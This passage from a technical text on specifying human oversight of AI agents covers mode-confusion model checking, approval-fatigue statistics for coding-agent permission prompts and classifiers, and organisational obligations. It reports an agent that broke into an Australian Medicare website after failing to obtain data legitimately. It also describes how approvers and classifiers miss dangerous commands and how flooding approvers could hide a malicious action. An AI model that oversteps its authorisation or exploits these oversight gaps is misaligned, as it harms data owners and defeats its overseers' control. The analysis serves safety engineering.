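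Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, and a colleague had already examined the autopilot by hand and suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude. In their version, selecting altitude hold also disarmed the capture. When Rushby made these changes, the search found a new mismatch. A pilot who armed the capture and then held the current altitude would lose the capture without knowing it.

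Rushby removed that effect, and the search found another problem. If the pilot pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off, the capture disarmed but the aircraft continued to level off. Once the autopilot ignored the button in that mode, the search found no mismatch in any of the model's seven reachable states.

When the autopilot disarmed the capture in the simulator, one window on the display went blank and another showed the new mode. The display would therefore have passed a check that it distinguished the two states, although the captain had only a tenth of a second to read it.

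Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that can reverse the pilot's belief at any moment. The cockpit in this version has a light that is on when the capture is armed, and the pilot checks it before every action. With the repaired autopilot, the pilot's belief is correct after each of the pilot's own actions. But this result depends on the pilot checking the light every time, so the list of environment assumptions has to include that habit.

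The model leaves out speeds and altitudes and allows events in physically impossible orders, such as reaching an altitude before getting near it. These extra runs can cause false alarms but cannot make the search miss a mismatch. Rushby did not know whether the rules matched the real autopilot, so the two later findings concern the repaired model, not any actual aircraft. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, later combined this kind of search with simulation so that each method could make up for what the other lacked.

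### Whose beliefs to model

Rushby's aim was to find designs that mislead people. A plausible account of what pilots believe is enough for that, so Rushby did not interview any. Engineers can take such an account from training material, or write a user manual as a state machine and compare it with the product. They can also compare the beliefs suited to one aircraft with the behaviour of another to find out what pilots who change aircraft need to relearn.

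Bredereke and Lankenau define more exactly when a machine matches what its user believes. The machine may do only what the user's model allows, and it must do what the model requires. The user's model can be less precise than the machine's behaviour. Somebody who dials a telephone number expects either a ringing tone or an engaged tone, without needing to know which, but would be surprised if their own telephone started ringing.

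They also describe the user's senses separately, because people respond to what they perceive. This gives four possible causes of confusion: the user misunderstands the machine, oversimplifies a correct understanding of it, misses an event or loses track of the current mode.

They tested their approach on Rolland, a motorised wheelchair that takes over from its user to avoid obstacles. The user whose beliefs they modelled was Lankenau, who had driven the chair extensively. They found three problems:

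- When the chair turns, its back swings outwards. It may brake for an obstacle behind the user's head, and the user sees no reason for it to stop.
- The user feels the joystick move immediately but feels the chair respond later, and can give a second command before noticing the effect of the first.
- Lankenau believed that the chair always straightened its steering when it stopped. In fact, a user can turn the steering while the chair is standing still, and may need to do so to get round a nearby obstacle.

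Lankenau had seen the chair's source code, so even an expert's beliefs can be worth checking. After corrections, the model checker searched about 100,000 states and found no further confusion.

But all three corrections changed the description of the user, not the chair. The modelled user now knew what he could not see, perceived everything without noticeable delay and understood the steering. Bredereke and Lankenau acknowledge that the proof applies only to this user, and only while his beliefs stay the same. They also suggest a light that shows when the chair has taken over, to help users who have not learned these lessons.

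### Generating an operator's mistakes

Operators can press the wrong key even when they fully understand the machine. To study such mistakes, engineers start with a task model of the correct procedure. The model breaks a job into activities and each activity into single actions. It also includes rules for their order and conditions for when each activity may start, repeat and finish.

*Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) adds mistakes to such a model automatically. At each step, the operator can perform the right action, skip it, repeat it, or perform any other available action before, after or instead of it. A series of these mistakes can also put the steps in the wrong order. A counter limits the number of mistakes in a run because, in many systems, an operator who can do anything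 can always cause an accident, such as a pilot crashing the aircraft.

The main example is a radiotherapy machine that resembles the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. It treats shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with X-rays, which need about 100 times the beam current. In X-ray mode, a spreader must be in place to weaken the beam and distribute it evenly. The property to check is that the machine never fires at X-ray power with the spreader out of place.

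The operator presses X or E to choose a treatment and then checks the data on the screen. If the data are correct, the operator presses Enter; if not, the operator presses Up to go back. When the screen shows that the beam is ready, the operator presses B to fire.

If the operator makes no mistakes, the property holds in all 1,648 states that the model checker visits. When the researchers allowed one mistake, the model checker found this sequence:

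1. The patient needs the electron beam, but the operator presses X. The machine moves the spreader into place and selects X-ray power.
2. The operator notices the wrong data and presses Up.
3. The operator presses E. The spreader moves out of the way, but the power takes time to change.
4. The operator sees the right data and presses Enter.
5. The screen shows that the beam is ready, and the operator presses B. The machine fires at X-ray power without the spreader.

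The operator makes only one mistake, notices it and corrects it as the procedure requires. The design fault is that the machine can show the beam as ready while the power is still wrong. Bolton and colleagues changed the condition for "ready" to require the right power, and the property then held with up to four operator mistakes.

This property excludes only one way to harm a patient. After the redesign, an operator could still choose X-rays by mistake for a patient who needed the electron beam, then mistakenly confirm the data. The machine would deliver the X-rays with the spreader in place, so the property would hold. An analyst who started from the losses to patients would want a second property, that the machine delivers the prescribed treatment.

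The method does not model time, so it cannot generate actions that are too early or too late, or estimate how likely the operator is to press B before the power changes. If the task model has no next step for the operator's situation, the search abandons that run, although a real person would probably try something. The search grows roughly exponentially with the number of mistakes. In one benchmark with 16 possible actions and eight mistakes, it used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

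Later work describes operators' mistakes in more detail. Bolton (2017), in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, classifies them by how they depart from the task. Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021), in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, assign them probabilities, so an analyst can estimate how likely a failure is as well as check whether it can happen.

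### Modelling why people make mistakes

A cognitive model derives a person's actions from their goals, knowledge and perceptions, so mistakes can arise without an analyst inserting them. For example, people often forget the remaining steps once they have achieved their main goal, as when they take their money from a cash machine and leave their card behind. A task model can generate this omission but treats it like any other, whereas a cognitive model can explain it. Some cognitive models also distinguish novices from experts.

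*How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) reviews ACT-R and SOAR, two general models of human thinking that simulate memory and reasoning. Both are too complex for a model checker to use without a lot of simplification, and the simplified versions tend to suit only the case they were made for.

Another group of models uses logic to describe what people know and believe. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) point out that such logics usually assume people know every consequence of what they know. An approver modelled this way could never overlook a contradiction between two dates on the screen. Of the 12 entries in their comparison of formal models, three can reason about beliefs and one can handle probabilities, but none can do both.

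The main types of model answer different questions:

| Model of the operator | What it can find | What it cannot predict |
|---|---|---|
| Any input the interface accepts | Whether any sequence of inputs leads to harm | Whether a person would ever enter it |
| Mental model | Designs that surprise somebody with a particular belief | Surprises for people with other beliefs |
| Task model with generated mistakes | Harm that a limited number of mistakes can cause | Why people make those mistakes or, without probabilities, how often |
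| Cognitive model | Mistakes that follow from the mental processes it includes | Mistakes with other causes |

The first type is the easiest to build and makes the fewest assumptions about people, so it makes sense to begin there. If no input can cause the harm, the analyst does not need a model of the operator for that property. If some input can, the analyst can use the other models to help check whether an ordinary belief or slip would be enough to cause it.

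### People, agents and robots in one model

*Towards the Formal Verification of Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* (Stocker, 2013) extended verification from one operator and one machine to whole teams. It starts with Brahms, a language NASA has used to simulate astronauts and robots working together. A Brahms model gives each person, robot and software agent its own beliefs, and records the facts of the world separately. Rules determine what each does when it holds certain beliefs. Activities take time, and a team member who notices a relevant fact may interrupt an activity.

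Stocker defined precisely how Brahms models run and built a tool that translates them for the Spin model checker. Spin can then check requirements, for example that an astronaut is never out of contact with the base.

In a case study by Stocker, a robot helps Bob, a man with dementia, at home. The model also includes a care worker and a software agent for the house. The team members follow fixed routines, and the uncertain event is a fire, included to test how the routines cope with an emergency. The study therefore focuses more on whether the routines fit together than on how Bob might depart from his. Modelling fixed routines can still reveal mistakes, and while building the model Stocker found that one wrongly defined condition could stop the robot from ever starting to clean the dirty plates.

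Two simplifications limit what such a check can show. First, when one team member tells another something, the message directly changes the other's beliefs, so nobody mishears or ignores what they are told, including warnings. Second, where a rule should choose a team member at random, the translated program always takes the first suitable one it finds. The search therefore misses every run that begins with a different choice, a defect that Stocker planned to correct.

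Stocker acknowledges that no model can guarantee how a person will behave, because people can be unpredictable and irrational. Askarpour also doubts that a completely realistic model of a person is a reasonable goal.

A specification does not have to predict what a particular person will do. The analysis of the radiotherapy machine shows that, in the model, no combination of up to four of the listed mistakes makes the redesigned machine fire at X-ray power without its spreader. This is a claim about the machine for a stated range of human behaviour.

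Someone still has to justify the range. If operators often make five mistakes, or mistakes that the model leaves out, the result guarantees less than it seems to. A failed check needs less justification, because a design in which one plausible slip can kill a patient needs attention even if nobody knows how often operators make that slip.

### What the approver sees

Suppose the deletion agent proposes records in batches of 500. The screen lists the first 20 customers, followed by "and 480 more". One click approves the whole batch and counts as a separate approval for each record.

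A much smaller model is enough to reveal the problem. Let each batch contain three records and the screen show two names:

| Records in the batch | What the screen shows | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, Baker, Clark | Adams, Baker and 1 more | Approve |
| Adams, Baker, Davis | Adams, Baker and 1 more | Reject |

Davis is a current customer whose record came from another system with the wrong date. The approver would recognise the name, but the screen doesn't show it. Since the two screens are identical, even a careful approver can't reliably accept the first batch and reject the second. This is why E3, the assumption that the approver rejects wrong deletions, fails.

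This suggests a more precise version of E2: if two batches look the same on the screen, approving either one deletes the same records. Listing every customer number would satisfy this condition, but few approvers would recognise a customer by number, so the screen also has to show whatever distinguishes a needed record from an unneeded one, such as the customer's name, the date of the last order and the system the record came from. By Heymann and Degani's reasoning, it can leave out details that would never change the decision.

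The batch might also change while the approver is reading. If the agent adds a newly flagged record just before the click, and the click approves the batch as it now stands, the approver has agreed to a deletion that was never on the screen. The captain in the flight simulator had the same problem when the autopilot changed mode a tenth of a second before the captain acted. To prevent this, each approval should include the numbers of the records that were on the approver's list.

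It is also safer for ordinary code to build the list from the same record numbers that it will send to the database. A language model could describe its batch as "500 inactive customers" and be wrong about some of them. The approver would then be relying on that description, as the operators at Three Mile Island relied on the misleading valve indicator.

Generating possible operator mistakes can expose further problems. The approver has to open a batch, read the list, remove any record that the company needs and click "Approve". If the approver skips the reading, needed records can get through, and no change to the screen can completely prevent that. Another mistake is an accidental double click, which approves an unread batch if the next batch appears immediately with its button in the same place. The company can prevent this mistake by returning the approver to a list of waiting batches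 after each approval, so that the next one has to be opened deliberately.

These changes move part of E2 into the agent's specification. S now also requires the code to delete only records that were on the complete list the approver had open when approving. E2 still assumes that the list gives enough information about each record for the approver to judge whether the company needs it, and that the approver's screen displays the list as the code produced it. The second assumption can fail if, for example, a narrow window cuts off the column of dates.

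A complete list also takes longer to read. At ten seconds a record, a batch of 500 takes 83 minutes. A model of the screen can show that Davis's name is on the list, but finding out how often approvers would notice it requires measuring them at work.

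## Specifying human approval from measured behaviour

E3 is the assumption that the approver rejects wrong deletions. Taken literally, it means that the approver rejects every wrong deletion, which nobody would defend. A testable version would specify the rate at which people reject wrong deletions and the conditions under which they achieve it.

The most direct evidence on such rates comes from coding agents. These agents have often asked developers to approve commands one at a time, because a wrong command can delete a developer's files or send passwords to a stranger.

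### What 1,053 testers approved

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, would by default stop asking most individual and team customers to approve its actions. Instead, a classifier, here a language model, would judge the actions and allow or block them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the change. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

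Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected the dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same commands. People caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

This decline is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Some of the decline may also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, because those who click quickly get there sooner.

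In normal use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure by itself doesn't show how carefully they review, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. Users reject only 3 percent of single commands but 39 percent of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do, so they evidently engage more with plans. However, a developer may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous actions.

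Many commands run without anyone being asked to approve them. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

The experiment may understate how careful people are at work, because the testers had no project of their own at stake. The commands were clearly dangerous, and people would probably catch fewer subtle ones. Anthropic was also defending a commercially appealing change to its own product. It reports that business customers who use the classifier complete about 25 percent more code changes.

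Some evidence comes from real projects. Among sessions that safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose the classifier may have been doing different work. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but points out that the classifier let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

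### Two checks that miss the same commands

It is tempting to keep both checks and count on each to catch what the other misses. Anthropic's figures show how well that would have worked. The classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Person rejected | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
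| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either check can stop a command, the two together stop 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone.

People caught 14.6 percent of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2 percent of those it allowed, presumably because some dangerous commands are hard for both to recognise. An engineer who knew only the two separate miss rates, 86.4 percent for people and 11.0 percent for the classifier, would probably multiply them and expect both to miss 9.5 percent of dangerous commands and the two together to stop 90.5 percent. That second figure is too high because the calculation assumes that people are as likely to catch a command the classifier has missed as any other.

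The difference between 90.5 and 89.6 percent looks trivial because the classifier makes nearly all the catches in either case, but it looks larger relative to what people add. If people's catches were independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught 6. If each command counts as a separate trial, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

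The share of cases that two checks both miss is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second check's miss rate *on the cases the first has missed*. The second rate can only be measured on those cases. The error from assuming independence can also grow with each added safeguard. Three checks that each miss 10 percent of cases let through one in a thousand if they are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same cases.

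Whether the person can overrule the classifier matters even more. The total of 943 applies only if either check can block a command on its own. In many designs, the classifier instead passes suspicious actions to a person, who may approve them. A dangerous command is then stopped only if the classifier flags it and the person rejects it, which happened for 137 of the 1,053, or 13 percent. People might be more careful with a command they knew a classifier had flagged.

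*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some idea of how people handle actions that a model refers to them for approval. In its experiment, 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. For one group, a model selected which actions needed a person's approval. It selected all seven, and people approved 46 percent of them. The prompts described each action neutrally and did not recommend a decision, so people might have approved fewer if the prompts had included the model's reasons. Blocking every action the model selected would have stopped all seven, but also 3 of the 11 actions that the task required.

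### Why other studies find higher rates

A second group in Yan's experiment approved or denied each action and stopped 59.6 percent of those that went too far. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports a similar rate for a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Over about 40,000 plays, the average player caught two thirds of the threats.

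These rates are more than four times Anthropic's. One likely reason is that harmful requests were more common. They made up 7 of 18 requests in the experiment and about a third in the game, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. The players also knew they were looking for threats. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of frequency, but older research on automation is consistent with this explanation. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of work on pilots and other operators, people get worse at spotting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them.

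Automation complacency, which the Tempe investigators described in Uber's operator, adds to this. It affects experts as well as novices, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, and is more likely when the machine is very reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that it occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do for a developer mid-project. Improving an agent can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch, so a catch rate measured on an early, error-prone version may be too high for the version that replaces it.

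Seeing an agent make a mistake can restore a reviewer's attention, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects overall. They fixed 12 of 24 when the defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the participants were reviewing code rather than approving actions. Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign that they had caught the defect, since they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it.

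Choosing conscientious approvers may not help much either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent still often approved some type of action without a close look. The figure was 70 percent among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43 percent among those who knew of none. The survey can't show why, but it gives no reason to expect a warning about the risks to make approvers careful.

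The rate also depends on what the harm looks like. Players of the scalex.dev game missed 12 percent of obviously destructive commands but 35 percent of those that overstepped the agent's task, for example by reading stored passwords. The command they missed most often, at 65 percent, was "npm run analyze". It runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, and the log just above the prompt showed that this script sent data to an outside address. 45 percent of players blocked a harmless command that clears old build files, apparently because it looks like a dangerous one.

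*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. It finds that prompts showing a command but not its effect were a factor in 31 of them, and that automatic approval by the user was a factor in 80.

Every request the deletion agent makes is a deletion, so approvers who judge by appearance can't tell a wrong request from a right one unless they know something about the customer. In Yan's experiment, 12 of the 34 people who decided on every action let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

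### The classifier's rate has conditions too

The 89 percent figure is for obviously dangerous commands, so it does not by itself justify replacing the company's approver with a classifier. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the classifiers in three coding agents on jobs such as clearing out old files, where an action was wrong if it touched something outside the permitted scope. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 and Codex's approved 78 of 84.

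Most of these errors came from missing information. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a series of experiments, but didn't say to delete only the user's own. For 132 of the 143 wrong actions, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating the scope, the classifiers missed 8 to 26 percent of the wrong actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Using a stronger model without that sentence did not reliably help.

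Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a less favourable figure, reporting that a previous version of the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic warned that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Such review may well be better than a classifier, but the later experiment gives little reason to expect it from people who answer prompts all day.

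A classifier for the deletion agent would lack the same information, because it cannot detect a need that nobody has recorded. Where the company can state a rule exactly, such as "never delete a record with an unpaid invoice", ordinary code can enforce it without this kind of miss rate.

### What to ask, and how often

If people catch little when they answer many small requests, one remedy is to ask them less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and whose reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20 percent. When the system referred all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when it referred only the riskiest 64 percent of actions. This difference follows from the assumed fatigue, so it is not evidence about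 real people, but it shows how extra requests can do harm by using up attention that a later one needs. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones.

A limit on prompts per session therefore makes sense, though the evidence doesn't establish a safe number, and Anthropic's testers were poor reviewers from the start. The specification also has to define what happens at the limit. The remaining requests should wait for another session or another approver, because approving them automatically would reward whoever flooded the approver with requests.

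The repetition of approval requests may matter as well as their number. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two reasons doctors might ignore computer warnings: they have too much to process, or they have seen the same warning too often. Capping the number of approval requests addresses the overload, while removing requests that almost always get the same answer addresses the repetition.

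Fewer approval requests usually means larger ones, and a larger request helps only if the approver can judge it. A request to approve the removal of 500 records with one click gives the approver little information for a large decision. A plan is better because it can state in a few lines which records the agent will remove and why, but the agent may not follow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Relying on a plan in this way is safe only if code outside the agent checks every action against the approved plan.

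People can also set rules in advance, but they may avoid committing to a decision. A third group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including deletion. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and later approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about under these rules. Overall, this group stopped only 40 percent of excessive actions, a smaller share than the group that decided every case, although Yan did not assign all of its members at random. An organisation that wants a firm boundary should set the "never" rule itself rather than leave the choice to a busy approver.

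Making actions reversible also helps, because it limits the harm from mistakes that nobody catches. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that practitioners already consider whether they can undo an action, and suggest that approval prompts should show whether they can. A system can then let reversible actions through and keep its few approval requests for the rest. Willison would go further and keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

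### A measured version of E3

With these choices, the deletion agent sends one request a week instead of a stream of batches. The approver sees a plan, for example "delete customers with no order, claim or invoice for seven years", with the number of records from each source system and the complete list underneath. Approving the plan approves each record on that list for one deletion, so S still holds. The totals can reveal mistakes that are hard to see in single records. For example, if 480 records come from a system that the company took over last year, somebody may ask whether their dates are right.

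Records on which two sources disagree go to the approver one at a time, with a limit of perhaps 20 a session. The 30-day recovery period for deleted records stays in place.

The approver also needs evidence beyond what the flagging program used. If both rely on the date of the last order, a wrong date will lead both to the same mistake, just as the classifier and the testers missed some of the same commands. An unpaid invoice from the accounts system or a note from the sales staff could help the approver catch what the program missed.

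Under the revised E3, the approver rejects at least *p* percent of the wrong deletions that have passed the flag and the code's checks. This rate applies to sessions of no more than 20 single decisions, when wrong deletions are as rare as in normal work and the screen shows evidence from a second source. Approving whole plans needs a separate rate, since nobody has shown that people who reject many plans reject the harmful ones.

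The company does not yet know *p*. Anthropic's figures come from testers judging commands, not office staff judging customer records, so they are only a rough indication of how low *p* might be. Suppose 20 wrong deletions reach the approver each month. A designer who assumes that approvers catch 95 percent expects one to get through. At the testers' average rate, 17 would get through, and at their late-session rate, 19. That is close to the 20 that would get through if *p* were zero, so the company loses little by setting *p* to zero until it has its own measurement.

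One of the three routes from S to R relied on the approver rejecting every wrong deletion, and no realistic value of *p* can support it. The argument for R now has to rest on the other two routes, through the flags and legal holds or through the backups. An estimate of how often the company loses a record should still include the approver's rate. But some of the hours approvers now spend on routine batches might be better spent checking a sample of deleted records while the company can still restore them.

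## Writing down roles, authority and procedures

Both remaining routes to R depend on E4, the assumption that the organisation enters legal holds on time and can restore backups. E4 doesn't define "on time", name anybody responsible, or specify what happens when a hold is late.

An organisation using an agent system decides who may instruct the agent and what an instruction authorises. It assigns people to look after data and backups and to report failures. Its staffing and incentives also make some behaviour likely, whatever the rules require. A specification can state much of this as precisely as it states rules for software.

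### What an instruction authorises

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents released to the Australian parliament. The agent tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that its models had used Australian government websites in unauthorised ways.

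No wording of the task could have authorised the break-in, because only Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website, could permit anyone to use its non-public data. A company can't give an agent authority that the company doesn't have. For each action, a specification therefore needs to require both that someone whose role allows it has asked for the action and that the owner of the data or system has agreed to that use.

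The deletion agent's specification, S, requires approval from "a person", so a sales trainee's approval would satisfy it. A table of roles corrects this:

| Role | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Sales staff | Report a missing record | Approve deletions |
| Approver | Approve or reject deletions | Change the rule that sets flags |
| Legal staff | Place and release holds | Approve deletions |
| Managers | Set how long to keep records | Release a hold |
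| Backup team | Restore records | Shorten the 30-day recovery period |

Ordinary code can enforce most of this by checking the role of whoever sends each command.

### Formal models of organisations

Researchers who study systems of many agents have developed formal languages for such rules. Three of the best known are Moise+, OperA and electronic institutions.

Moise+ describes an organisation in three parts. The first lists the roles, how many agents may fill each one, which roles one agent may hold together, and who has authority over whom. The second breaks shared goals down into missions. The third links the other two by stating which missions each role may or must take on. In the deletion example, the first part could forbid one person from being both the approver and the manager who sets the approver's targets.

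OperA separates an organisation's aims from how its members achieve them. It describes an activity by the states that members must reach and leaves the steps between those states open. An agent takes on a role by accepting a contract, which can include sanctions for breaking it.

An electronic institution divides an organisation's work into scenes, such as the stages of an auction, with rules about who may send which message and when. Software relays messages between agents and blocks any that break the rules. An illegal bid never reaches the auctioneer, so this kind of rule needs no sanction. But the software cannot make a lawyer enter a legal hold. For obligations like this, somebody has to notice the violation, and it has to have a consequence.

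To include an organisation in a proof, Fisher, Dennis and Hepple, in *Modular Multi-Agent Design*, treat a team or an organisation as an agent that contains other agents. They call it a context. Its members have their own specifications, and the context adds a further condition, Υ:

(SPEC_A ∧ SPEC_B ∧ SPEC_C ∧ Υ) ⇒ SPEC

Here ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". If the three members behave as specified and the context guarantees Υ, the whole satisfies SPEC. An agent can belong to several contexts and takes on constraints from each, so Fisher and colleagues require that all these constraints can hold together. For example, if the accountants require a record to be kept for ten years and the privacy officer requires it to be erased after seven, checking this reveals the contradiction before the agent meets such a record.

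The example given for Υ is that every message an agent sends eventually reaches the others in the same context. A message that arrives a year late satisfies this, so an organisation's rules need deadlines. The formula also takes Υ to be true, so if Υ is "legal staff enter holds", the proof assumes that they do. But a rule only expresses what the organisation wants, so it can serve as an environment assumption only if there is evidence that people follow it.

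### One obligation in full

An obligation that somebody can check needs a person or role who owes it, an event that starts the clock, a required result, a deadline and a consequence for missing it. For legal holds, it might read as follows:

*When a notice of a lawsuit or an investigation reaches any employee, legal staff must place every record it covers on hold within 24 hours, as measured by the mail system and the database. If they do not, the agent must stop deleting, and the head of the legal department must receive an alert, within one further hour.*

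In temporal logic, for any record r that the notice covers, this becomes two rules:

G(notice(r) → F≤24h held(r))

G((notice(r) ∧ G≤24h ¬held(r)) → F≤25h (stopped ∧ alerted))

G means "always", F≤24h means "at some moment in the next 24 hours", and G≤24h means "at every moment in the next 24 hours". The first rule is the obligation, and the second gives the consequence of violating it.

Writing the rules out reveals two faults. The first is that the code cannot detect the violation. Until legal staff enter the hold, the notice may exist only in somebody's inbox, so the deletion code has no record that the 24 hours have begun. The people who are late would also have to report it themselves.

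Making the code keep records by default solves this. Each working morning, a named member of the legal staff confirms that no notice older than 24 hours is waiting. The code deletes nothing without that day's confirmation, so records are kept if the legal staff are ill, overworked or away for the weekend. Old personal data may then be kept too long, so the managers also need an alert when several days pass without a confirmation.

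The second fault is that the company can lose the record even if everybody meets the deadline. Suppose a notice arrives at nine, the agent deletes the record at noon and legal staff enter the hold at five. A shorter deadline would narrow this gap but not close it. Instead, whoever enters a hold should also search the records deleted in the past 30 days and have those covered by the hold restored.

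### Workload, habits and incentives

A product recall brings 60 notices on a Monday morning. Matching each one to customer records takes 20 minutes, or 20 hours in total. One person working an eight-hour day can enter 24 of the holds before the Tuesday morning deadline, and the other 36 are late. Moise+ can be used to specify how many people must fill a role, but showing that the number should be three takes a separate calculation. The role models describe people's obligations to each other, but do not by themselves show whether anyone has time to meet them.

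Written roles and procedures also omit informal habits. For example, holds may always have been on time because a paralegal phones the database team whenever a large case is coming. When the paralegal retires, holds start arriving late, even though the company has filled every role and changed no rules. An analyst is more likely to discover the calls by asking how staff entered the last ten holds than by reading the procedure.

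Incentives can also defeat a rule. If legal staff lose a bonus for each late hold, they may date a notice from when they opened it, so the mail system should record the start time. The daily confirmation creates pressure too, because managers who want the deletions to continue will want someone to give it.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued that pressure to save money and effort gradually moves everyday work towards the limits of safe operation. In the 1990s he developed AcciMap, a way to trace the causes of an accident upwards through an organisation and beyond it. The analyst puts the outcome at the bottom of a diagram and the immediate causes, such as equipment and people's actions, just above it. Company decisions go higher up, and regulators and government go at the top. Arrows connect each cause to what it contributed to. Investigators have used AcciMap for accidents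 in aviation, health care and rail transport, partly to avoid blaming whoever was closest to the accident. An AcciMap of the Tempe crash would run from the car's software up to the State of Arizona.

Analysts use STPA to work out in advance how control could fail, whereas AcciMap starts from an accident that has already happened. An AcciMap can therefore include an informal habit that no procedure mentions, provided investigators find out about it, but it covers only the causes of that one accident.

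### How long Australia waited

OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare website on 19 June, Australian time. The government's response began almost three months later. An AcciMap of that delay, much simplified and in table form, might contain these causes:

| Level | Cause |
|---|---|
| Government | Processes for cyber incidents assumed a malicious attacker |
| Organisations | OpenAI wanted to complete its investigation first, and Services Australia checked the relevant inbox once a day |
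| People and procedures | OpenAI sent its notice to an address meant for tips from the public |
| Software | The website carried out instructions that anyone could send through its public interface |

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI waited because it wanted to give agencies a detailed account. The company later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The finding about government processes comes from the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). The review also found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits.

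What such a limit would achieve depends on when its clock starts. The dates in Information Age divide the delay as follows:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Breach, 19 June | OpenAI has recorded it internally, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record | Email to Services Australia, 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email | Staff find it in a daily check, 11 September | About 36 hours |
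| Staff find the email | They confirm the fault, 15 September | 4 days |
| Email | Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials know | 9 days |

Suppose a law had given OpenAI 72 hours from 12 August. Services Australia would have heard on 15 August instead of 10 September, but that is still 57 days after the breach. If the clock had started only when OpenAI finished investigating, OpenAI would have controlled the start of its own deadline. A duty to notify also gives a company a reason not to look, so it needs a duty to search alongside it. With invented time limits, the checkable statements might be:

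1. **Search:** the developer checks the logs of every agent run for unauthorised access within seven days of the run.
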